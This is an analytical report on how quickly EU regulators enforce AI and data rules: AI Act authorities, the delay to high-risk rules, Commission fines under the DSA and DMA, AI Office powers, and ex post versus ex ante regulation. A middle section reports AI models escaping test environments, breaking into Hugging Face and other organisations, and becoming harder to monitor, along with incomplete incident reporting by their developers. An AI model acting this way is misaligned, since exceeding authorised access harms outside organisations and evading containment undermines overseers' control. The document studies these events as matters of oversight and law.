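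The authority's quickest route may be to check the company's paperwork. If the CE mark, the declaration of conformity or the database entry is missing, Article 83 lets the authority order the company to supply it and restrict the tool if the company does not. The authority does not have to prove bias, but the company can fix its paperwork without changing how the tool ranks women.

### Compared with the GDPR

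If the Milan complaint concerned the Dublin company's use of personal data, Ireland's DPC would lead the case and the Italian authority would have to wait for its draft decision. Under the AI Act, the Italian agency itself investigates the tool, so the case does not join the DPC's backlog. The company also cannot choose its regulator by choosing its headquarters. Any of the five countries can open a case, so the speed of enforcement depends on the fastest authority.

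The AI Act also makes it easier for early national action to last. An urgent national ban under the GDPR, like Norway's on Meta, lapses after three months unless the EDPB acts. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national ban is confirmed if no one objects within three months, and other countries must then act too.

The Act sets no deadline for the investigation, which is usually the longest stage. In the Facebook case, 451 of the 1,681 days came after the DPC had circulated its draft. The longest route under the AI Act, from the order to correct the tool to the Commission's decision, takes about 204 days. If the end of the Facebook case had taken that long, the whole case would have been about 247 days, or 15%, shorter. This comparison understates the benefit in one respect, because the country that acts first can impose its ban about six months before the Commission decides. But the GDPR's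 new 15-month limit for draft decisions will make it stricter than the AI Act on investigations.

The new system may also create delays. All five authorities could ask the company for the same documents and test the same tool, then reach different conclusions. If the German authority accepted a corrected version that the Italian one rejected, Italian employers might be unable to use a tool that was legal in Germany until the Commission decided. Authorities can propose joint investigations with the Commission. National representatives also meet on the European AI Board, where they exchanged experience of market surveillance in November 2026, but Marcelin notes that the Board can only advise and coordinate, and that researchers expect uneven enforcement.

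The AI Act could also lead to more lawsuits. A company that disputes a GDPR decision usually sues in the lead authority's country. Under the AI Act, it could probably challenge each national ban in the courts of the country that imposed it, and some bans might be suspended while others stay in force.

Alternatively, none of the five authorities might act, because none is responsible for leading the case and each can wait for another to pay for the evaluation and defend the ban in court. Under the GDPR, critics of a slow case at least know which authority to blame. Inaction seems a greater danger than duplication in the first years, because the subject is new to most of these authorities and some countries have not yet designated any authorities.

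### Which countries are ready

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of national plans. In March 2026 the Commission's list named contact points in eight of the 27 countries. Three of these, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were marked as awaiting final national adoption.

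The Future of Life Institute's tracker gave this picture on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline:

| Status | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One authority, a draft law or an announcement | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
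| Neither authority designated | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany became the tenth country in the first group. Its implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026 and gave a central role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy (Techkoll, *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll*, 2026). Other countries may have followed, since Poland's lower house passed its bill in June and Greece expected a draft that month.

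People may have nowhere to complain even after their country has designated authorities. The tracker counts Denmark as ready because a 2025 law names three authorities there. But on 6 August 2026 the newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). The two accounts may differ because the Danish law covers only some of the Act's rules.

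In June 2026, Austria was one of six countries with no market surveillance authority to receive complaints under the AI Act. Its broadcasting and telecommunications regulator had an AI service desk, but only to support implementation. The gap already matters because the Act's first prohibitions, such as the ban on emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. States did not need an authority until six months later, and in the six countries still without one, the bans had applied for more than 16 months with no national authority able to enforce them under the Act.

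All 27 countries have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, but not all have named their market surveillance authorities. The difference is probably due to effort, since governments only had to list existing bodies, whereas a market surveillance authority needs new powers, which usually require legislation. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that misses the deadline, but these are also slow.

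### One authority or fifteen

Ireland divides market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, and its notifying authorities are two ministers and the medicines and communications regulators. The enterprise minister is the contact point until a new National AI Office takes over coordination, which the government planned for August 2026. Finland also relies on existing regulators, including its energy, transport and medicines agencies. A Dutch draft law would use ten authorities, and a Latvian report recommends 12 to 14. By contrast, Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the notifying authority, market surveillance authority and contact point.

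Dividing enforcement among several authorities makes sense for products that already have a regulator. A medicines agency that inspects a medical device can examine the AI inside it at the same time. Hiring software is harder to assign because it raises questions of employment, equality and data protection. If several bodies have a claim to the case, or none wants it, the file may pass between them before anyone opens an evaluation. Similar delays occur under the GDPR when authorities transfer complaints between countries, but here they could arise within one country. A single authority avoids such transfers, but it needs enough expertise to judge both hiring software and medical devices, which a small country will find hard to provide.

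Several countries, including Denmark and Malta, have given part of the enforcement of the AI Act to their data protection authorities. Luxembourg's draft law would make its data protection commission the main market surveillance authority. These authorities know how to investigate technology companies, but they have GDPR backlogs. From April 2027 many of their new GDPR cases will have deadlines, while AI Act evaluations will not, so they may well put the AI cases aside when staff are short.

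The Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias, but Hungary's market surveillance authority is the minister for enterprise development. A minister whose job is to promote business may find it difficult to take a successful domestic product off the market.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

The AI Act's requirements for hiring tools were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force and postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The Commission had proposed the amendment only eight months earlier, in November 2025.

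| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The recitals give two main reasons: technical standards arrived late, and governments were late to designate national authorities. The Act's requirements are general, and standards translate them into tests and procedures. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without standards, the Dublin company would have had to decide for itself how much bias testing was enough, and might have had to repeat the work once a standard appeared. Governments had also designated too few authorities to answer its questions or check its decisions.

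Some delay is reasonable, because a rule that companies cannot interpret and nobody enforces would protect few applicants. But governments missed their own deadline, and companies then received more time. Job applicants, who caused neither problem, must wait another 16 months for protection. The lack of authorities is the weaker reason for delay, since a company can test its tool for bias without a regulator. Civil society groups opposed the postponement, arguing that it weakens protection for the people these systems assess.

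The Act's exemption for existing systems lengthens the delay for some tools and makes it indefinite for others. If the Dublin company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but tools that only private employers use have no final deadline. The exemption was already in the original Act, but the postponement extends it to products first sold during the additional 16 months.

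It is hard to predict how many tools will stay exempt. Software changes often, and a major update would end the exemption, but this rule gives companies a reason to avoid major updates, including those that would make a tool fairer. In the meantime, an applicant who suspects discrimination has to rely on equality law and the GDPR.

### Systems that move to the AI Office

The Omnibus also took systems that a company or corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model away from the national authorities and put them under the AI Office alone. If the model's developer sold the hiring tool itself, the Italian agency could not ban it under Article 79. Hiring is not among the exceptions, which include AI in products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions.

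Employers that only use the tool would remain under national supervision. A dispute about one biased ranking by a Milan employer could therefore involve both the AI Office, which would decide whether the developer had built the tool properly, and the Italian agency, which would decide whether the employer was using it properly.

Which authority is responsible also depends on who owns the company. If the developer of the underlying model bought the Dublin company, responsibility for the tool would probably move to the AI Office, perhaps during an Italian evaluation. National authorities would then face much the same problem as when OpenAI opened its Irish subsidiary.

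A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act. The office has up to four months to reply that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. An undisputed national ban could have bound the other member states within that time. For these systems, the Omnibus has thus made every other authority depend on one regulator again, as under the GDPR's one-stop shop. National authorities have less influence than under the GDPR, though. The AI Office must notify them before it bans a system from their market and consult them where appropriate, but they cannot force a dispute to a vote by objecting.

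For products such as ChatGPT, a single regulator can examine the model and the chatbot together, and one decision can cover the whole EU. Whether the AI Office will be quicker depends largely on its staff. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for it, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI evaluation unit had 36 employees just before the new powers took effect.

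The recitals make a very large platform's risk assessments under the DSA the starting point for AI built into the platform, such as Grok on X, although X left Grok out of its assessments. The AI Office can still investigate on its own, but the recitals let it use information gathered under the DSA only if the company agrees. If X refused, the Commission would have to ask X for the same documents twice.

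## Enforcement by the European Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also decides alone under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and, for the largest platforms, under the Digital Services Act (DSA). National authorities cannot block its decisions. If the GDPR's delays came mainly from getting national authorities to agree, the Commission should be much faster.

### The first fines

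The Commission opened its first formal DSA case on 18 December 2023, against X, less than four months after the law's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million. It found that X's sale of the blue checkmark, which had once marked verified accounts, could mislead users about who was behind an account. It also found that X's public archive of advertisements was hard to use, and that the company obstructed researchers who were entitled to its public data. The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 working days to present a plan for the other two problems. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

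The DMA's duties took effect for Apple and Meta on 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened cases against both 18 days later. On 23 April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making European users choose between personalised advertising and a paid subscription, because the DMA requires Meta to offer an equivalent service that uses less of their data. Both companies appealed.

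The next table compares these cases with two that ended in commitments by TikTok and with three large inquiries by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Durations run from the formal opening of each case to the decision.

| Case | Law | Opened | Decided | Days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, rewards for watching videos | DSA | 22 April 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 105 | Binding commitments |
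| Apple, App Store | DMA | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 394 | €500 million |
| Meta, consent or payment | DMA | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 394 | €200 million |
| TikTok, advertising archive | DSA | 19 February 2024 | 5 December 2025 | 655 | Binding commitments |
| X, checkmark and transparency | DSA | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 718 | €120 million |
| TikTok, transfers to China | GDPR | 14 September 2021 | 30 April 2025 | 1,324 | €530 million |
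| Facebook, advertising | GDPR | 20 August 2018 | 31 December 2022 | 1,594 | €210 million |
| Google, location data | GDPR | February 2020 | 21 September 2026 | about 2,400 | €403 million |

The slowest of these Commission cases took little more than half as long as the fastest Irish one. But the list understates how long Commission cases take, because it contains only finished ones. The Commission opened a DMA case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, on the same day as those against Apple and Meta, and had not decided it by the end of 2025, 21 months later. The X decision also left out the hardest part of the original case, on illegal content and disinformation. Checking whether an advertising archive works is far easier than judging whether a platform has done enough about illegal posts. By 3 December 2026, the newer case about Grok's sexualised images had been open for 311 days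 without a decision.

### How much centralisation explains

The X case was 606 days shorter than the DPC's inquiry into TikTok's transfers to China. Only about 70 days of the TikTok inquiry came after the DPC sent its draft to the other authorities, so consulting them accounts for roughly an eighth of the difference. The DMA cases against Apple and Meta were 1,200 days shorter than the Facebook case, in which the stages after the draft took 451 days, or about 38% of the gap. In both comparisons, most of the Commission's advantage comes from the investigation stage, which the DPC, like the Commission, conducts alone.

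The Commission decided the Apple and Meta cases faster than the X case partly because of differences between the DMA and the DSA. The DMA lists what gatekeepers must and must not do and requires them to report to the Commission on how they comply, so the Commission could open its cases within three weeks of the duties taking effect. The DMA also tells the Commission to aim for a decision within 12 months of opening a case, a target the Commission missed by less than a month for Apple and Meta. The DSA has no such target, and the X case took almost twice as long.

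The Commission was already a central enforcer of competition law, but without a list of obligations like the one in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), so its competition cases are a useful control. It opened its case about Google's promotion of its own shopping service on 30 November 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion on 27 June 2017. The case took 79 months, about as long as the Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry into Google's location data. The European Commission had to define a market, prove that Google dominated it and show that the conduct could harm competition. The EU wrote the DMA largely so that the Commission would not have to do this.

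The Commission can also choose its cases more freely than a data protection authority, which has to handle every valid complaint it receives. It has more money too, because the DSA lets it charge the largest platforms an annual supervisory fee, whereas Irish taxpayers fund the DPC. These advantages come with centralisation, but the EU could give some of them to a national authority without moving any cases to Brussels.

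The DPC and the Commission face different political pressures. Ireland wants to keep the companies that employ people there, while the Commission has an interest in trade with the United States, whose government objects to EU rules for American technology companies. In December 2025, weeks after the X fine, the American government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. The DPC is independent by law, but the commissioners who decide on a fine belong to the same college that negotiates over tariffs. This gives the Commission a reason to delay that the DPC does not have, though it does not prove that trade has slowed a case.

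Fast enforcement also achieves little if platforms do not change. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes research that used AI models to classify posts from 2023 and 2024. It found no overall decline in harmful content after the DSA took effect, despite improvements on some platforms. That period ended before the first DSA fine, so the research cannot show whether fines work, but it does suggest that new duties and open investigations were not enough to reduce harmful content overall.

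### Orders that apply during an appeal

The Commission has a clearer advantage once a case reaches court. An appeal to the EU courts does not suspend a Commission decision, so a company that disputes a fine usually has to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. In April 2026, by contrast, the DPC had more than €4 billion in fines that it could not collect. For orders, the rule is the same as in Ireland: they stay in force unless a judge suspends them.

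EU judges rarely suspend a Commission decision while a company challenges it. In November 2023 TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged its designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA and asked for a suspension. The General Court's president refused the suspension in February 2024, and the court dismissed the challenge that July. In the Google Shopping case the appeals lasted until September 2024, more than seven years after the fine, but Google had to change its search results in 2017.

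In December 2025, under threat of further penalties from the Commission, Meta agreed to offer EU users a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. This was more than seven years after noyb's complaint about Facebook. The DMA case had taken 13 months to reach a fine, and Meta agreed to the change seven or eight months later. The Commission deserves only part of the credit, because the change also followed years of GDPR decisions against the same business model.

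### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's newest role is to supervise general-purpose AI models. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained powers to investigate providers and enforce their duties, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, explains. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

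*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, Lawfare, 2026) describes the office's powers as a sequence. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or to the source code. It can also start an evaluation after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

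Under Article 93, the AI Office can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it did with TikTok Lite. Christoph considers this potentially powerful because it could produce results without years of litigation, but warns that accepting vague assurances would lead companies to think the office is unwilling to confront them.

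Article 101 sets the maximum fine:

*maximum fine = the higher of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million*

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and the two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face up to €1.5 billion. The 3% figure is lower than the maximum under the GDPR (4%) and the DSA (6%).

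The Act sets no time limit for the office's evaluations or for national ones, and no deadline for the office to decide on a measure.

### Duties a year before powers

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the gap as an adaptation period. Companies had a reasonable case for one, because the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how a provider can meet its duties, appeared only three weeks before the duties took effect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not.

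The AI Office used the year for informal supervision. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, describes the approach as very cooperative. Providers could use the time to work out whether their models carried systemic risk, write their documentation and appoint a representative.

The legislature built in a lag between the date the duties took effect and the date they could be enforced. If a company broke its duties on the first day, no authority could order a remedy for at least 365 days, however quickly it noticed the breach. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have even longer, until August 2027, to comply. The duties already applied during that first year, so the delay counts as enforcement lag, although the AI Office could not have shortened it.

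### The Hugging Face incident

The gap mattered almost immediately, because in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was public by 22 July, as Pană (2026) reported for Forbes Romania in *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*. The Commission's powers were due to take effect 11 days later.

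| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI agents target RubyGems, an online software registry |
| July | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face |
| 31 July | The Commission presents its enforcement team |
| 2 August | The AI Office's powers take effect |
| 24 August | The office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | Independent researchers reveal the RubyGems incident |
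| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |
| November | The Commission puts further questions to both companies |

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a report on RubyGems and had not reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, September 2026). OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

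The AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is unclear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. How long detection takes depends on this threshold, because outsiders can seldom see what happens inside a laboratory's tests. Researchers with no obligations to the EU exposed the RubyGems activity about four months after it took place. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

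### Whether the Act covers tests

A harder legal problem is whether the AI Act applied to the Hugging Face incident at all. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the office's authority. If they are right, a laboratory could lose control of an unreleased model without breaching the Act, and the office could not bring a case until the model was released.

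One answer is that the exemption depends on the model. Stan identified one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, a later test of it was not a pre-release test. In September the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Article 55 suggests that the rules also cover testing before release, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A rule about development would achieve little if every test before release were exempt. But a company could argue that the duty begins only once the model is on the market, and then only requires it to review how it built the model. The text allows both readings, so a court may have to decide between them, which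 would delay enforcement in the first case that depends on the question.

If the exemption covers such tests, faster investigations will not help, and the legislature would have to change the law. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to close gaps in the Act.

### The first requests

The office sent its first requests on 24 August, 22 days after gaining its powers and about a month after the hack became public. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office sent them to only some developers of the most advanced models because it had already been in close contact with several. The office asked how the companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also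 asked more than 30 companies about copyright, focusing on those that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, August 2026).

A company that does not answer receives a second request and risks a fine for not answering only after that. Starting with questions to many companies also takes longer to produce a result than investigating one suspected breach, but it can reveal breaches that nobody has reported. Christoph had recommended such a routine round of requests in May, so that gaps would be found before companies came to treat them as normal.

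The Commission then asked more specific questions about the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, had given the office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

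This is a quick start by the standards of data protection cases. The DPC opened its inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 16 months after the model's release. But the Commission was already quick to open cases under the DSA and DMA, and in late November it was still gathering information about the incidents. If the AI Office took as long from its first requests for information as the Commission took from opening the Apple and Meta cases to deciding them, it would decide in September 2027. At the pace of the X case, it would decide in August 2028. Both dates are rough, since a request for information comes before a formal case, and the office may accept commitments long before then.

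An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, also signed by the researcher Stuart Russell, asks the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, the signatories also want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. Otherwise, even a fast reply to a request would give the office only the company's own account.

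### Staff and critics

The office has few people to do such checking. The New York Times counted about 40 in its AI safety unit in September, which may be the same unit that had 36 employees in July. The DPC employs 295 people. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the DPC handles everything from hospital records to social networks, while the AI Office's unit deals with a few dozen companies at most. But those companies' models change far more often than a hospital's records system. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

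The office's workload is also growing. It is taking over systems from the national authorities and has opened channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These channels should speed up detection, but staff must read each tip. In 2026 the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, so a separate Commission team now supervises the same product. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments. Even a single enforcer needs internal cooperation when two of its departments hold different information.

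Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI did notify the office, so his complaint holds only if the notification came after the post. His call for more active enforcement has stronger support, because the RubyGems case showed that the office may not hear of an incident at all.

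Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the Commission's working methods did not suit fast-changing technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. He spoke roughly two months after the powers took effect, which was too early to expect a fine from any regulator, but the Commission's staffing could already be judged because it had known the date since 2024.

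On 11 September, before Voss's remarks were reported, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October Virkkunen pointed to the requests for information as proof that enforcement had begun. Neither addressed the complaint about resources. According to the New York Times, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences of doing so alone.

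## Whether enforcement after the fact is too slow for AI

In September 2025 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), announced a campaign for international limits on AI. "The goal is not to react after a major incident occurs," Segerie said, according to holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), but to prevent large and possibly irreversible risks. The general argument against relying on ex post enforcement for AI has four premises:

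1. Enforcement takes years.
2. AI products change within months.
3. By the time a remedy takes effect, the harm is done, and sometimes nobody can undo it.
4. A late penalty does not deter.

If all four claims are true, regulators should concentrate on controlling AI before release. The claims vary in strength, and the argument works much better for some kinds of harm than for others.

### Stopping a practice and ruling on it

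Final decisions in data protection law take years. The decision on the complaint about Facebook took four years and seven months. The European Commission is quicker, but still needed 13 months to fine Apple and Meta under the DMA. Nobody knows yet how long a case under the AI Act will take.

Regulators can stop a practice within weeks, even if they need years to rule on whether it was lawful. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT four months after its launch and obtained changes from OpenAI within 29 days. The DPC got Meta to pause its AI training plans before training began. Users mainly need the practice to stop, but a block does little for people in other countries when a company refuses to cooperate, as DeepSeek did.

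### How many models fit inside a case

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. At that pace, the number of releases during a case is:

*releases = length of the case in weeks × 4 ÷ 7*

This gives about 30 releases during a one-year case and 119 during a four-year case. The table also shows slower rates, because seven weeks is a short period to extrapolate from and models released so close together probably share much of their design.

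| Pace of releases | During a one-year case | During a four-year case |
|---|---|---|
| Four in seven weeks | 30 | 119 |
| One every three months | 4 | 16 |
| One a year | 1 | 4 |

Even at the slowest replacement rate, a company will have replaced its product several times before a four-year case about it reaches a decision. The DPC's inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 was 26 months old when Gemini 4 Neon came out, and Google had moved its chatbot to another model before the inquiry began.

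A decision about an old model can still be useful, because the law's duties bind the company. If the DPC finds that Google should have carried out an impact assessment for PaLM 2, the same reasoning will apply to later models that Google trains on similar data. The AI Act's duties to document a model and summarise its training data also recur with each release, so when releases are frequent, a single ruling on such a duty can govern dozens of models. An earlier decision can also support quick enforcement later, as it did when Norway relied on an EDPB decision to ban Meta's advertising.

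Rulings on technical questions become outdated sooner. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets providers choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate" and justify their choice. If the AI Office found one model's protections against hacking inadequate in 2026, that finding would help little in judging a different set of protections in 2028.

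AI agents make this worse because their behaviour can change as they encounter new tools and tasks, even if the company releases nothing new. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on sale. The speed of AI development is therefore a good reason to expect safety findings to go out of date, but not findings about consent, training data or transparency.

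### Harm that a later order can and cannot repair

How much a delay matters depends on the harm:

| Kind of harm | Example | What a remedy can do four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Individual and largely reversible | A chatbot makes a false statement about someone | Correct the statement and compensate the person |
| Cumulative | Staff abroad keep opening users' data | End the practice, but not repair the past four years |
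| Sudden and irreversible | A developer publishes a dangerous model for download | Punish the developer and perhaps deter others |

A person who has waited four years for a correction or a payment has a legitimate complaint, but the remedy is still worth having. However, many small individual harms can add up. A biased hiring tool that wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a month will have rejected 48,000 after four years, and few of them are likely to get the job they applied for.

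Speed matters most when harm is cumulative. If the harm continues at a steady rate, halving the length of a case halves the damage done during it. Most cases against generative AI so far, including those about training data, at least partly concern this kind of harm.

Enforcement after the fact comes too late when harm is sudden. McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had already hacked three organisations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise the same problem. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, and that thousands of copies without safety features are already in circulation. The AI Office could order the developer to withdraw the model, but the order would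 not reach people who had already downloaded it.

Being able to switch an agent off does not solve the problem either. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a kill switch works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. Once an agent has published someone's private messages, for example, there is no such state.

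The length of the enforcement lag matters little for sudden and irreversible harm, because even a decision issued the next morning would come too late. Such harm is a strong argument for prevention, however fast Europe's regulators are. But faster enforcement after the fact would help a great deal with cumulative harm.

### What a late fine is worth

A company that weighs up whether to break a rule will discount a fine it may have to pay in several years, because it can use the money in the meantime:

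*expected penalty = probability × fine ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years*

The discount rate is the yearly return the company expects on its money. An established company might use 10%, while a start-up competing for market share might use 30% or more. The table shows how much of a fine's value remains after discounting, and how many months of harm occur if the practice continues until the decision.

| Years until the fine | Value kept at 10% | Value kept at 30% | Months of harm |
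|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 77% | 12 |
| 3 | 75% | 46% | 36 |
| 5 | 62% | 27% | 60 |

At a 10% annual discount rate, imposing a fine after five years instead of one reduces its present value by about a third, while the harm grows fivefold.

The company also profits more the longer a decision takes. Suppose it earns €1 million a month from an unlawful practice and faces a 50% chance of a €100 million fine. If the decision comes after one year and ends the practice, the expected fine is worth €45.5 million today and the profits €11.4 million. If it comes after five years, the expected fine is worth €31 million and the profits €47.5 million, so breaking the law is profitable. The two amounts are equal if the decision comes after about three and a half years, which is less time than the Facebook complaint took.

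A regulator could correct this with a larger fine. In the five-year case, €153 million would be enough to cancel out the profits. Limits on fines leave room for this if the company is growing, since they usually depend on its turnover in the year before the decision. The value of the limit in today's money changes with the company's growth:

*value of the limit = limit today × ((1 + growth rate) ÷ (1 + discount rate))^years*

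If turnover grows by 10% a year and the discount rate is also 10%, the maximum fine keeps its present value however long the case takes. For a company that doubles in size every year, delay greatly increases the maximum fine. If its turnover starts at €1 billion, the AI Act's limit of 3% rises from €30 million to €960 million in five years, which is worth about €596 million today at the same discount rate.

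Tying fines to turnover is less reassuring than it looks. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and they have to consider how serious the breach was as well as how large the company has become. A fast-growing company may also owe part of its growth to the breach. A developer that trains a model unlawfully, wins a large market with it and then pays 3% of one year's turnover may consider the fine worth paying.

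The probability of a fine also matters more than its timing. In the example, cutting the delay from five years to one raises the expected penalty by 46%, while doubling the probability raises it by 100%. A regulator that wanted only to deter companies might do better to bring more cases than to finish each one sooner. Some delays also make a fine less likely. For instance, the first authority loses its competence if the company moves its headquarters during the case, as OpenAI in effect did.

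The delay to the order matters more than the delay to the fine, because a regulator can raise a fine to account for a five-year delay but cannot undo the harm to users during that time. The main exception is sudden harm, where only the threat of a penalty could have made the company more careful beforehand.

### Liability and regulation

For decades, economists have compared acting before harm occurs with acting afterwards. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a working paper published in a law journal in 1984, set out four considerations for choosing between safety regulation and liability, under which victims sue for damages: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

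Developers' knowledge is usually a reason to prefer liability to rules set in advance, because a developer understands its model better than a regulator does and can choose the cheapest way to make it safe. But the incidents of July 2026 suggest that developers do not always know what their models will do.

The case for regulating in advance is stronger when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a start-up with €100 million in assets takes a 1% risk of causing €1 billion in damage. The expected damage is €10 million, but the start-up can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is €1 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on a safeguard worth €10 million to society. Larger companies could pay for more damage, but probably not for the worst cases on the Commission's list of systemic risks, which includes biological and nuclear incidents.

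Companies may also avoid being sued. Rejected job applicants may not know that software ranked them, and people harmed by an AI agent may struggle to prove whether the fault lay with the model, the tools it used or the company that deployed it.

A regulator that checks products in advance has to check the harmless ones too, so its running costs depend on the number of companies. Liability costs little until something goes wrong. On cost, liability is therefore the better fit for the many businesses that sell ordinary AI products, but a regulator can afford advance checks on the few dozen developers of general-purpose models.

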